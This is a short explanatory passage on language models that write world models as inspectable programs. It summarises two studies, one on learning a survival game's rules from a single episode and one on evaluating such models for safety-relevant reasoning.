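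A language model can write a world model as a program, which people can inspect. In *One Life to Learn*, Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025) did this for a survival game with randomly moving enemies. Their system observes a single episode of play, proposes rules in code, and gives more weight to the rules that best predict what happened. They tested whether the resulting model gave the true next state a higher probability than impossible ones, and it did better than an earlier method in 16 of 23 scenarios. When they tried several strategies inside the model, it also correctly identified the better one.

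An expert could read and correct these rules, which is impossible with billions of network parameters. But the researchers had rebuilt the game so that the program received its complete state, whereas a robot in an office never has complete information about its surroundings.

Such programs are also harder to check outside a game. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) treats the quality of these models as a safety concern, because a safety calculation can include only the people, options and consequences that the model contains. It points out that existing measures often compare a model with a correct reference version. For many real situations, no reference version exists, and people may disagree about what one should contain.
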